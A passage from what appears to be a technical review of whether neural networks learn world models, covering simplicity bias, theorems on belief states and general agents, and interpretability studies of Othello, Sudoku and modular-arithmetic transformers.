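where K(f) is the length in bits of the shortest program for f. The sign ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows.

The logarithm comes from specifying the positions of the non-zero weights. If every weight is 0, δ or −δ, the left side is the number of non-zero weights. Listing N of them takes about log₂ N bits each, almost all for the position, so the network can be written as a program of about N log₂ N bits. Conversely, Musat shows how to store a K-bit program in the pattern of zero and non-zero weights, using about K / log₂ K non-zero weights, and adds a fixed circuit that reads the pattern and runs the program.

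The result connects weight decay precisely to simplicity, without reference to any domain. With a suitably chosen penalty, the best possible solution compresses the data nearly as well as the best explanation under Solomonoff's weighting. But gradient descent may never find that solution. Most networks in use are also not looped, although Musat notes that looped designs are becoming more common. Nor does the theorem account for the experiments with random weights. Musat found that as looped networks with independently drawn weights grow, either small total weights become vanishingly rare or, when only a few weights are non-zero on average, almost none of the networks ever output anything.

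### Does simplicity explain success?

Calling a network's bias a preference for simplicity can make it sound better justified than it is. Sterkenburg points out that any predictor can count as favouring simplicity, because any assignment of probabilities corresponds to a code in which the more probable items have shorter descriptions. The claim that networks favour "simple" functions is therefore informative only if it specifies the code, as does the claim that they favour functions that compress well under Lempel–Ziv. Sterkenburg accepts the findings of Mingard and colleagues as interesting and possibly significant, but regards them as a starting point. We still need to explain why this particular bias suits the data that people care about.

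Sterkenburg and colleagues add that the classical theorems apply to simple classes of functions, and they know of no theorem that links an individual function's simplicity to its success on new cases. A small class can consist entirely of complicated functions. Conversely, the curves sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, α, yet their signs can match any pattern of yes-or-no labels on any number of suitably chosen points.

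Valle Pérez and colleagues do use a theorem about success on new cases, and a calculation with it makes the objection clearer. Let P(U) be the total probability, under random weights, of all functions that fit m training examples. Suppose training chooses among those functions in proportion to their probability. Then, with a confidence of 1 − δ, where δ is now the accepted chance of failure, the expected error ε on new cases satisfies

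−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1).

With 1,000 yes-or-no labelled examples and 95% confidence, the error is at most about 8% if P(U) is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If the labels come from coin flips and P(U) is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the limit is 51%, which is no better than guessing. The formula contains no measure of simplicity, so the guarantee holds for any bias that makes the observed labels fairly probable. A bias towards compressible functions helps because many real data sets happen to have compressible patterns, which is a fact about the world that no theorem about networks can establish. The formula also depends on the assumption about training, which experiments by Pakman and colleagues contradict for small data sets.

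Simplicity bias also differs between networks. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* traces much of it to the choice of nonlinear function inside each unit. In its experiments, an automated search designed that function for each data set. The search adjusted the function's shape, described by about 50 points on a graph, repeatedly trained new networks with it, and kept the changes that improved accuracy on held-out examples. For image classification, the designed functions were hardly better than ReLU, and a search that started from ReLU ended with a smooth variant that engineers already use. When the task was to output the digit in an image as a number, the designed functions did clearly better than ReLU, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions.

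The designed functions also helped on 16 tabular data sets, where they closed the gap between neural networks and decision trees. Plain ReLU networks usually do worse than decision trees on such data, probably because a small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. So the usual bias is generic in that it contains no facts about images, but engineers developed it largely on images, and it suits images unusually well. That weakens the claim that one general-purpose network will learn nearly any domain, although the remedy here was a search over data that required no expert knowledge.

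### When the simple function is a shortcut

The most serious difficulty for the formation of abstractions is that the simplest function that fits may rely on the wrong property. Water birds usually appear in front of water in photographs, so a classifier can do well by using the background. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* reports that different designed functions steer networks towards different image features in such cases. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends distrusting simple solutions to hard problems. If a problem took evolution millions of years to solve and has puzzled engineers for decades, an easy solution probably relies on superficial features of the training data. The paper uses a small network to detect shortcuts. If a network with very limited capacity can solve the task, the data probably contain a shortcut.

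More data can change which solution a simplicity bias favors. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest total description of the rule and the labels together. For N examples, the part of that length that depends on the rule is L + N·D, where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and D is the average number of extra bits per label caused by its imperfect predictions. Suppose that a rule based on the background has L = 100 and D = 0.5, and a rule based on the bird has L = 1,100 and D = 0.1. The background rule gives the shorter total description up to 2,500 examples, and the bird rule does beyond that. This supports Gwern's expectation that general solutions replace shortcuts as data accumulate, provided the shortcut makes enough mistakes in the training data. If every water bird in the data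 appeared in front of water, D would be zero for the background rule, and it would remain favored however many examples of the same kind were added.

The same arithmetic can favour an unreliable rule when data are plentiful. Suppose a third rule also uses the location of each photograph and the habits of the birds there, with L = 10,100 and D = 0. Beyond 90,000 examples it gives the shortest description, yet it may fail in a new place. Marty and colleagues tested both transitions by training networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour and a small watermark also carried information about the answer, but how reliable that information was depended on the source of the image. Colour was easy to use, whereas the watermarks required the network to memorise many patterns. As the number of examples grew, the features that trained networks relied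 on changed as the shortest description did. On this account, a network relies on the shape of the digit only between two amounts of data. Above the upper one, its predictions improve on familiar sources but become less dependable on new ones.

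## Theorems on when a learner must represent the hidden state

A preference for simple functions can lead a network to learn the structure behind the data, but it can also lead to a shortcut. Premise 3, that the simplest way to predict well is to represent that structure, therefore needs its own argument. Several theorems support it under conditions that real networks only partly meet.

### Belief states

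A hidden Markov process has a state that observers never see. At each step it emits a token and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. The Zero-One-Random process, for example, cycles through three states. It emits 0 in state S₀, 1 in state S₁ and the result of a coin flip in state S_R, so its output has the form 01R01R, where each R is random.

Someone who knows these rules but not the current state can assign a probability to each state. This list of probabilities, η, is a belief state. After a token x, the correct new belief is

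η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where each entry of the table T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the process emits x and moves from one given state to another. The column of ones, **1**, adds up the new values, so that dividing by their sum makes them total 1.

Suppose the observer starts with a probability of 1/3 for each state and sees a 1. S₀ never emits a 1, so it contributes no weight. S₁ always emits a 1 and then moves to S_R, which gives S_R a weight of 1/3. S_R emits a 1 half the time and then moves to S₀, which gives S₀ a weight of 1/6. Dividing by the total of 1/2 gives probabilities of 1/3 for S₀, 0 for S₁ and 2/3 for S_R. If a 0 follows, the same calculation gives 1/2 for S₀, 1/2 for S₁ and 0 for S_R.

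After the tokens 10 or 01, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. After 01, the observer knows that the state is S_R, and the token after next is certain to be 0, whereas after 10 it has only a 1/4 chance of being 0. A predictor that treated the two cases alike would predict the next token just as well but the one after it worse.

Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield proved a general version of this in 2001. It applies to a recurrent network, which carries a list of numbers h from each token to the next and can't look back at earlier tokens. If such a network predicts each next token as well as possible, then for any two pasts a and b,

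P(future | a) ≠ P(future | b) implies h(a) ≠ h(b).

To see why, suppose h(a) and h(b) were equal. The network would then make the same predictions after a and b, however the sequence continued. If the two futures differ, the correct next-token probabilities must differ after some continuation that is possible after both pasts, so the network would be wrong in at least one case.

The assumption most likely to fail is perfect prediction, which no language model achieves. The conclusion also requires only that the network keep pasts with different futures distinct. It doesn't require the network to merge pasts with the same future, so a network that stored every token would satisfy it. This matters for transformers because they can access all the earlier text. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats the presence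 of belief states in transformers as a hypothesis to test.

### Belief states in trained transformers

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and emits the tokens A, B and C. Beliefs about three states can be plotted as points in a triangle whose corners represent certainty, and for Mess3 the correct beliefs form a fractal. Each layer of a transformer reads and adds to a list of numbers (64 here) called the residual stream. The researchers fitted a linear probe from the residual stream to the correct beliefs. The probe's output reproduced the fractal, even when they fitted the probe on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the output collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

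For Mess3, the beliefs are arranged much like the next-token probabilities, so this experiment can't show which of the two the network represents. A second process emits two random bits and then a third that shows whether they differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's representations of these states matched distances between the beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) much better than they matched distances between the next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The probe needed activity from all layers at once, since no single layer contained the full arrangement.

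A transformer can solve the same task perfectly without representing beliefs linearly. Rick Goldstein built one by setting its weights by hand. The experiments did not show how a network updates its beliefs. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) later proposed a way attention layers could do this in *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations*.

When a process has several parts, a learner can form a submodel of each by tracking a separate belief state for it. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on tokens that each combined the outputs of five hidden processes, with nothing to indicate that a token had parts. Each process had three hidden states, so tracking every combination would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately would take 2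 × 5 = 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the transformer's activity, and it represented the processes in nearly perpendicular subspaces.

Replacing some tokens with random ones made beliefs about the five processes depend on each other, so tracking each process separately lost useful information. The transformers still compressed their activity to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and expanded it only later. They therefore learned to track the processes separately first, even though this made their predictions worse. Recurrent networks showed a similar but less consistent tendency.

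Two networks that predict equally well may represent information differently. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) compares transformers and recurrent networks trained on random walks that must reach a fixed point on a grid after 20 steps. The walker's position and the time elapsed determine the probabilities of all future moves, but predicting only the next move requires less information. Both kinds of network made optimal predictions. In the transformers, position and time were linearly readable just after the first attention layer, and later layers converted them into a prediction. The recurrent networks had no such separate stage.

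Evidence from more realistic text is weaker. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had a language model write ordinary text while pushing its internal activity along one of eight unrelated directions. At each token, the active direction stayed the same with 95% probability and otherwise switched to a neighbour on a ring. A new transformer with 110 million parameters, trained only on this text, partly tracked the hidden direction. A linear probe matched an ideal observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.49 and identified the direction at 57.7% of tokens, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer. But a control network, trained on text in which the direction could switch to any of the other seven, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same text as the first network. Most of the result therefore came from recognising how each direction affects the words, and only a small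 part from learning how the directions follow one another.

Nobody knows the true hidden states for existing language models. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Google's Gemma-2-9B for groups of features arranged like beliefs and examined 13 candidates. In five of them, the features' combined position predicted next tokens better than any single feature in at least one of two tests. Only one of these five also gave a positive result when Levinson intervened on it, and its score of 0.42 was not far above the 0.36 for a randomly assembled group.

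### Many tasks and a preference for low degree

The theorem on belief states concerns distinctions that matter for prediction. Recovering the hidden variables is harder, because different sets of variables can explain the same data equally well. For example, if two independent quantities each follow a standard bell curve, rotating the pair produces two new independent quantities that also follow standard bell curves. *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) proves that a preference for simple functions can resolve this ambiguity when a network learns many tasks.

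In their model, the world consists of d hidden bits z, each −1 or 1. The network receives x = ψ(z), where ψ is invertible, so each observation determines the bits. The network converts x into d bits of its own, Φ(x), which all tasks share, and applies a separate function to them for each task. Zhang and colleagues measure a function's complexity by its degree, which is the number of bits in the longest product when the function is written as a sum of products of bits. The larger of two bits, for instance, equals ½ + ½z₁ + ½z₂ − ½z₁z₂, which has degree 2. They assume that the network fits every task exactly and that, among the solutions that do so, it learns the one whose parts have the lowest total degree.

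With a single task, a shared representation never reduces the total. With many tasks, it reduces the total by at least

Σ deg(hᵢ | Φ) − d²,

where deg(hᵢ | Φ) is the amount by which the representation lowers the degree of task i, and d² is the most that the representation itself can cost. With ten hidden bits and a saving of two degrees per task, the representation is worthwhile once there are more than 50 tasks.

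The mix of tasks determines which representation is simplest. If every function of the hidden bits is equally likely to be a task, all invertible recodings of the bits are equally complex on average. But if tasks of every degree occur and low-degree ones get some extra weight, then as the number of tasks grows without limit, each output of the simplest representation satisfies Φⱼ(x) = ±zᵢ for a different hidden bit zᵢ. The network therefore recovers the true bits, though possibly reordered or with reversed signs.

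A case with two hidden bits shows the idea of the proof. A network could represent z₁ and the product z₁z₂ instead of z₁ and z₂. A task whose answer is z₁z₂ would have degree 1 instead of 2, but a task whose answer is z₂ would have degree 2 instead of 1, since z₂ = z₁ × z₁z₂. If tasks like z₂ are more common than tasks like z₁z₂, representing the true bits gives a lower average degree.

Recovering the bits can also help on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the training cases all have few bits equal to −1, and the answer to a new task is the product of many bits. If the true bits simplify the task enough, every lowest-degree solution that works directly from x has a mean squared error above 1 across all cases, which is worse than always answering zero. A solution built on the recovered bits makes no errors.

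The least realistic assumption is that training finds the exact minimum of total degree, because real networks prefer simple functions only approximately. Requiring observations to determine the hidden bits excludes cases like the Zero-One-Random process, where the observer may remain unsure of the hidden state. The proof also needs some degree-1 tasks, in which a hidden variable is itself the answer, although Zhang and colleagues conjecture that many settings do not require them.

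The result also depends on architecture. A network's components make some functions simple to represent and others complex, so its ranking of functions by complexity may differ from the one that generated the tasks. Zhang and colleagues prove that the network still recovers the true bits if its components preserve the degrees of the basic products, but that with some unsuitable components the network's simplest representation scrambles the bits. They also replaced half of the ReLUs in each layer of a plain network with the identity function or a squaring function. The modified networks continued quadratic and cubic curves beyond the training range much more accurately. The same change helped a transformer predict the motion of thrown and colliding objects with unfamiliar speeds and sizes, although the standard transformer had also reached nearly zero training error. Squaring is especially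 useful for such motion, so these experiments are stronger evidence that a well-chosen bias helps than that a neutral one does.

### Agents that can achieve many goals

An agent might act well by following habits that work, without predicting the consequences of its actions. The good regulator theorem, a 1970 result often cited against this possibility, shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best controller follows a deterministic policy, and that policy could be to take the same action in every state.

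Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a more informative result. They assume an environment with finitely many states, all of them visible to the agent and reachable from one another, and with fixed probabilities P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. A goal may require a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or offer a choice between such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. An outsider who sees only the agent's choices can then calculate estimates P̂ that satisfy

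|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If the true probability is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is off by at most about 0.07 when n is 101 and about 0.02 when n is 1,001.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. Suppose pushing a door opens it with probability 0.3. The agent can aim for at most k openings in ten pushes or for more than k, and its first action commits it to one. When k is 2, "more than k" succeeds 62% of the time. When k is 3, "at most k" succeeds 65% of the time. A perfect agent therefore changes its choice between k = 2 and k = 3, so we can infer from its choices that the probability is between about 0.26 and 0.36. More pushes narrow this range, but an imperfect agent may switch early or late, which widens it.

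Long-term goals are essential. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal for every goal that depends only on the next step without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities.

In this theorem, an agent "contains" a world model if someone can work out the transition probabilities from its policy, its complete map from histories and goals to actions. An enormous table listing the right action for every history and goal would contain a world model in this sense. The definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg instead requires that a simple function recover the model from internal activity. The theorem does not guarantee this, because working out the probabilities means combining the agent's actions under many different goals, and its activity at any one moment need not include all the probabilities. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem also does not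 show that the agent uses the probabilities to plan. But their method does recover how states lead to one another, which a probe for the current state does not.

Of the theorem's assumptions, competence at every long goal is the most likely to fail. Richens and colleagues tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and every agent failed completely at some goals. Even so, the average error in the recovered probabilities shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem.

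*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that good average performance on the betting goals is enough. Suppose one side of a bet wins with probability 0.8 and the other with 0.2. If an agent chooses the worse side with probability w, its relative loss is 0.6w/0.8 = 0.75w, so an agent that loses at most 3% can choose the worse side at most 4% of the time. If the probabilities were 0.51 and 0.49, the same loss would allow it to choose the worse side about 76% of the time. Good performance therefore requires only the distinctions that substantially affect success.

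The same reasoning extends to agents that see only part of their environment. If an agent's memory is identical after two different histories, it must place the same bets after both, so it will lose when the better bet differs between them. To keep its average loss low, the agent therefore needs memory that distinguishes such histories. The theorem on belief states reaches a similar conclusion but assumes perfect prediction. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that the conclusion still holds if the agent chooses actions at random, provided δ is below one half. But as Nayebi points out, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must represent differences that its goals never test.

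### How a concept becomes a consistent direction

None of these results explains why concepts so often appear as consistent directions in a network's activity. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) solves this problem exactly for a simple network that learns about red and blue squares and circles. Subtracting the average activity for red circles from that for red squares gives a direction for shape among red objects, and doing the same for blue objects gives another. The abstraction score α is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

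When the score is high, a shape probe trained on red objects can also work on blue ones. If such a probe has a 2% error rate on blue objects when α is 1, its error rate is about 15% when α is 0.5 and nothing else changes.

The network has two layers and no nonlinear function. Yang and colleagues assume that its output weights are always the best ones for its current hidden layer, and that the data are symmetric between the two shapes and the two colours. Both the inputs and the targets (the correct outputs) may contain a signal that depends on shape alone and another that depends on the combination of shape and colour. The combined signal counts as noise, and ν is its strength divided by that of the shape signal. After unlimited training,

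α = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y)),

where νₓ describes the inputs and ν_y the targets. If νₓ = 0.5 and ν_y = 0.08, the final score is 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67. If either the inputs or the targets contain no combined signal, the final score is 1.

The square root comes from how each signal grows inside the network. While a signal's internal strength λ is small, λ grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to the signal's strength in the inputs times its strength in the targets. Once λ is large, its growth slows until λ² increases steadily at a rate proportional to the same product. The ratio of the two signals' internal strengths therefore approaches the square root of the ratio of their products.

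The scale of the starting weights affects the score during training, but not this final value. With very small starting weights, the exponential phase lasts longer. If the shape signal has the larger product, it gets far ahead of the combined signal, and α comes close to 1. The score stays there for a period that grows with the logarithm of 1/κ, where κ is the initial strength of the shape signal, and then declines to its final value. With large starting weights, the score never rises much above its final value. A network may therefore appear to have formed a perfect abstraction only because training stopped before the decline.

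Linearity is the assumption that real networks most clearly violate. Yang and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on images of coloured shapes and found, as predicted, that larger starting weights lowered the maximum score. They also extended the theory to very wide two-layer networks with nonlinear activation functions. With a smooth S-shaped function, the results stayed close to the linear case. With ReLU, the final score depended more on the inputs, and even targets with no combined signal guaranteed a score of 1 only when νₓ was at most 1. This difference may matter for language models, because the target in next-token prediction is one token drawn from many possible ones, so it tends to be noisier than a hand-made label. Yang and colleagues conjecture that functions like ReLU work well in language models because they let a network rely on clear structure in its inputs.

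## Small networks trained on games and arithmetic

The theorems describe learners that predict perfectly or succeed at a wide range of goals, which real networks rarely do. Board games and arithmetic allow a more direct test because researchers know the rules completely. They can generate millions of examples and compare a network's internal activity with the true state at every step.

### An Othello board learned from lists of moves

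In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A legal move traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs change colour, and may change back later. A list of moves therefore shows which squares are occupied, but working out the colours requires tracking these changes through the game.

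Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer to continue lists of moves from Othello games. Each move was one of 60 tokens, such as "A4", and nothing in the input indicated that there was a board or that A4 is next to B4. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. The researchers also trained a network on data that left out one of the four possible opening moves, and with it a quarter of all possible games. This network's predictions were illegal only 0.02% of the time on games it had not seen, so it can't have been reproducing memorised games.

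They then trained probes to tell from the network's activity whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong about at least 20% of squares. A more powerful probe, with one hidden layer, was wrong about only 1.7% at the network's best layer. On an untrained network, the same kind of probe was wrong about a quarter of squares, so the trained network, rather than the probe, must have done most of the computation.

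To find out whether the network used this board, Li and colleagues adjusted the network's activity until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour, then let the network finish its prediction. They compared the legal moves on the edited board with the same number of the network's top predictions and counted the errors. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game can reach, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is especially strong evidence that the network uses the board, because such positions can't have appeared in its training games.

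The failure of the linear probes depended on how the researchers had labelled the discs. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. Linear probes then reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% when the labels were black and white. If black discs and black's turn are written as 1, and white discs and white's turn as −1, the product of disc and turn is 1 when the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 when it doesn't. Converting between ownership and colour therefore requires multiplying by the turn, which a weighted sum can't do.

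Nanda and colleagues could also edit the board more simply, by adding a single direction to the activity at each layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's owner and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased a disc. In this form the board meets Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a world model, because a linear map recovers it from the activity, no comparably simple map recovers the owners from the move list, and the network's predictions depend on it. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and recovered similar board features from all of them.

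Adam Karvonen found comparable board tracking in a chess-playing language model in 2024. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest neural chess engine. They found that its network represents the best moves for future turns, and that in some positions its choice of move depends on those representations. This suggests that the network represents how one position leads to another. But Leela receives the board as input, with one token for each square, so it didn't have to discover the board.

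### Many narrow rules behind one board

A person would work out the board by replaying the game and updating the discs after each move. A game can last up to 60 moves, and an eight-layer transformer has too few layers to make that many updates one after another, so it has to compute each board from the list of moves in a few steps.

Much of that computation looks like a bag of heuristics. For example, one unit in an early layer counts B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs" if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied. This rule makes sense because a player who has just captured those discs is the opponent of whoever moves next. But it doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. It is also wrong when B4 or C4 already belongs to the player about to move, and later layers then have to correct the mistake.

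Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched for such rules systematically by fitting a small decision tree to each unit to predict its activity from the state of the board. In one late layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 units. Many of these units responded to particular patterns of discs that make a move legal.

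The researchers then switched off the units for one such pattern. On squares away from the centre, the probability of the move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions with that pattern, compared with 0.76% of the positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The units therefore do roughly what the trees describe, but the probability usually stayed above that threshold without them, so the network must have other ways of predicting the move.

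A probe can read the board from the network's activations even if the network computes it with this patchwork of rules, because the probe measures only the result of the computation. Suppose six rules each contribute evidence about who owns square D4, and each is sometimes wrong. If their errors rarely coincide, their total will nearly always indicate the right owner. Later layers can use that total without information about how earlier layers produced it.

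The network's internal board is therefore good evidence of abstractions, but there is less evidence that the network models how moves change the board. Nanda and colleagues found a direction in the network's activations that represents discs flipped by the latest move, and subtracting it changed the predictions accordingly. But nobody has found a single procedure that the network uses to flip discs across the whole board. The network also doesn't always need the complete board to predict legal moves. From about the middle of the game, it often computes the correct moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, perhaps because most empty squares are legal by then. Editing the internal board still changed its predictions in late positions, so it seems to use both the internal board and a shortcut.

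### One network, several rule sets

A network that learns one game may represent the board in a way that works only for that game. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained transformers on equal mixtures of two games to see whether each would form one internal model or two. In one variant of Othello, a move flips only the two end discs in a trapped line. If a player traps three discs, ordinary Othello flips all three, but the variant leaves the middle one unchanged. Another variant removes trapped discs and has different rules for legal moves.

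The networks trained on both games predicted moves almost as well as networks trained on only one. They also shared much of their board representation between games. Directions fitted to one game's boards could edit the network's representation of the other game's boards nearly as well as directions fitted to that game.

A third variant kept the ordinary rules but shuffled the names of the squares. The directions for corresponding squares were initially unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.03, where 1 means identical. The best rotation of the whole space raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions aligned in the same way. A single rotation also converted activity from one naming scheme to the other at every layer except the last, and the network then predicted the correct moves under the other names. Its model of the board was therefore largely independent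 of the tokens used to describe it.

The harder case is when the same sequence of moves is legal in two games but produces different boards. For ordinary Othello and a variant that leaves the middle discs unflipped, Chawla and colleagues traced how the network handles this to a few components in the fourth and fifth layers. One marks the squares where the two boards differ, and another passes this information to the layers that determine the next move. Of the probability the network gave to moves legal in only one of the games, 0.48 went to those legal in ordinary Othello. Pushing these components towards ordinary Othello raised that share to 0.68, and pushing them the other way reduced it to 0.01.

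The network represented both boards only where the training data often made both useful. Almost no random game of the variant that removes discs still looks like ordinary Othello after 12 moves. For the few that do, probes in the fifth layer recovered the ordinary board with about 99% accuracy but the variant's board with only 67%. Chawla and colleagues tested only one size of network and only pairs of games in equal proportions, so it remains unclear what happens with hundreds of overlapping rule sets.

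### A Sudoku model organised by constraints

A network's model of the world doesn't have to divide it up the way a person would. In Sudoku, every row, column and 3 × 3 box of a 9 × 9 grid must contain each digit from 1 to 9 once. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer on the steps that a conventional solving program took on 2.7 million puzzles. The trained model completed 97.5% of new grids correctly.

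Linear probes for the digit in each cell were only 80% accurate, but other probes could detect without error whether each digit was already present in each row, column and box. The rules depend on these 27 × 9 = 243 yes-or-no facts. For example, a 7 can go in an empty cell only if its row, column and box contain no 7. These facts don't determine where each 7 is, which explains why the cell probes did worse.

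The network used this information. In 300 puzzles, Kniazev and Fijalkow edited the network's activity to indicate that the digit it was about to place was already in the relevant row, column and box. The top prediction changed in 99% of cases. They also found units in the last layer that each responded when a particular cell had only one possible digit left, and made the network more likely to predict that digit.

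The training data contributed to this result, because the solving program had already put its deductions in a useful order. Even so, the experiment shows that negative results can mislead. Researchers who had probed only for the contents of cells would have wrongly concluded that the network had an imperfect model, as researchers did with Othello when they probed for colour.

### Adding numbers on a circle

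With arithmetic, researchers can examine a network's whole method as well as the state it produces. In addition modulo 113, the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network received each number as a separate symbol, with no indication that 5 comes between 4 and 6.

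The trained network places the numbers around circles and adds their angles. An ordinary clock, which adds modulo 12, shows how this works. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 is at 210 degrees and 8 is at 240 degrees. The network has the cosine and sine of each angle, which are −0.866 and −0.5 for 7, and −0.5 and −0.866 for 8. It combines them with two standard identities:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y = 0.433 − 0.433 = 0

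sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y = 0.25 + 0.75 = 1

A cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 correspond to 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock, the correct answer to 7 + 8. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the result. The answer 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.866, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on the circle, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, almost as much as the right one. The network solves this problem by using several circles at once. On the circle with frequency k, moving from one number to the next means going k/113 of the way around. The score for c is then, apart from a weight on each term, the sum over the frequencies k of

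cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

In the network that Nanda and colleagues examined most closely, the frequencies were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5, because it alone gets the maximum from every circle, and the number next to it scores about −2.

Several tests support this account. Sums of these five cosines explain 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the predictions clearly worse. The loss fell by 70% when everything else was removed, because the rest of the activity had been adding noise.

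### Why the general method appears late

Alethea Power and colleagues reported in 2022 that small networks can fit all their training examples early and begin to solve new ones only much later, which they called grokking. The network trained by Nanda and colleagues soon got every training pair right but did poorly on new pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data.

The change was more gradual inside the network. The researchers measured how much the network's performance on the training pairs depended on the five frequencies. For about the first 1,400 passes, performance hardly depended on them, because the network was memorising. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the network came to rely on the circles, although its performance on new pairs barely improved. It started to get new pairs right only in the next few thousand passes, when the memorised answers faded. *A Toy Model of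 Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to interference from the memorised solution, which adds noise that hides the general one.

Weight decay penalises large weights, so once both methods give the right answers on the training pairs, it pushes the network towards the circles, which need smaller weights. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking without weight decay or some other penalty on complexity. With enough training pairs, the delay disappeared and performance on training pairs and new ones improved together, which fits Gwern's argument about memorised sums.

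The network clearly found a general procedure that nobody built in. Weight decay, the bias that selected this procedure, is generic and contains no information about arithmetic. But because the procedure depended on that bias, the result supports premise 3 only where training penalises memorisation more than the general solution.

Networks also don't always learn the true rule when it is available. In *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on sequences modulo 127 in which each number follows from earlier ones. One rule adds the last three numbers, which gives 1, 1, 2, 4, 7, 13, 24. From the fifth number on, doubling the last number and subtracting the one four places before the new number gives the same result, as in 2 × 13 − 2 = 24. This shortcut uses two earlier numbers instead of three, but it can't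 predict the fourth number.

When such a shortcut became available early in a sequence, the networks learned it easily but struggled to learn the original rule. When it became available much later, they tended to learn the original rule directly. Weighting errors on the first prediction 40 times as heavily also pushed the networks towards the original rule. The rule that training favored thus depended on how the objective weighted the few cases that distinguished the two rules.

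A two-layer network could learn ten rules when a label identified the rule to apply, but only two when it had to infer the rule from the sequence. No network learned to infer four rules when trained on all of them at once, but introducing the rules one at a time made this possible.

### Whether similar networks use the same method

Ziqian Zhong and colleagues argued in 2023 that small changes in design lead networks to add numbers in different ways. They called the method above the clock and described an alternative, the pizza, which first treats the two points on the circle as arrows and adds them. The sum of the arrows for 7 and 8 points to 225 degrees, halfway between them, and later steps can double this angle to 450 degrees, which is the same as 90. The arrows for 1 and 7 point in opposite directions and cancel, so the network needs other circles for that pair. They reported that transformers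 with ordinary attention could learn the clock, while those whose attention always weighted both numbers equally learned the pizza.

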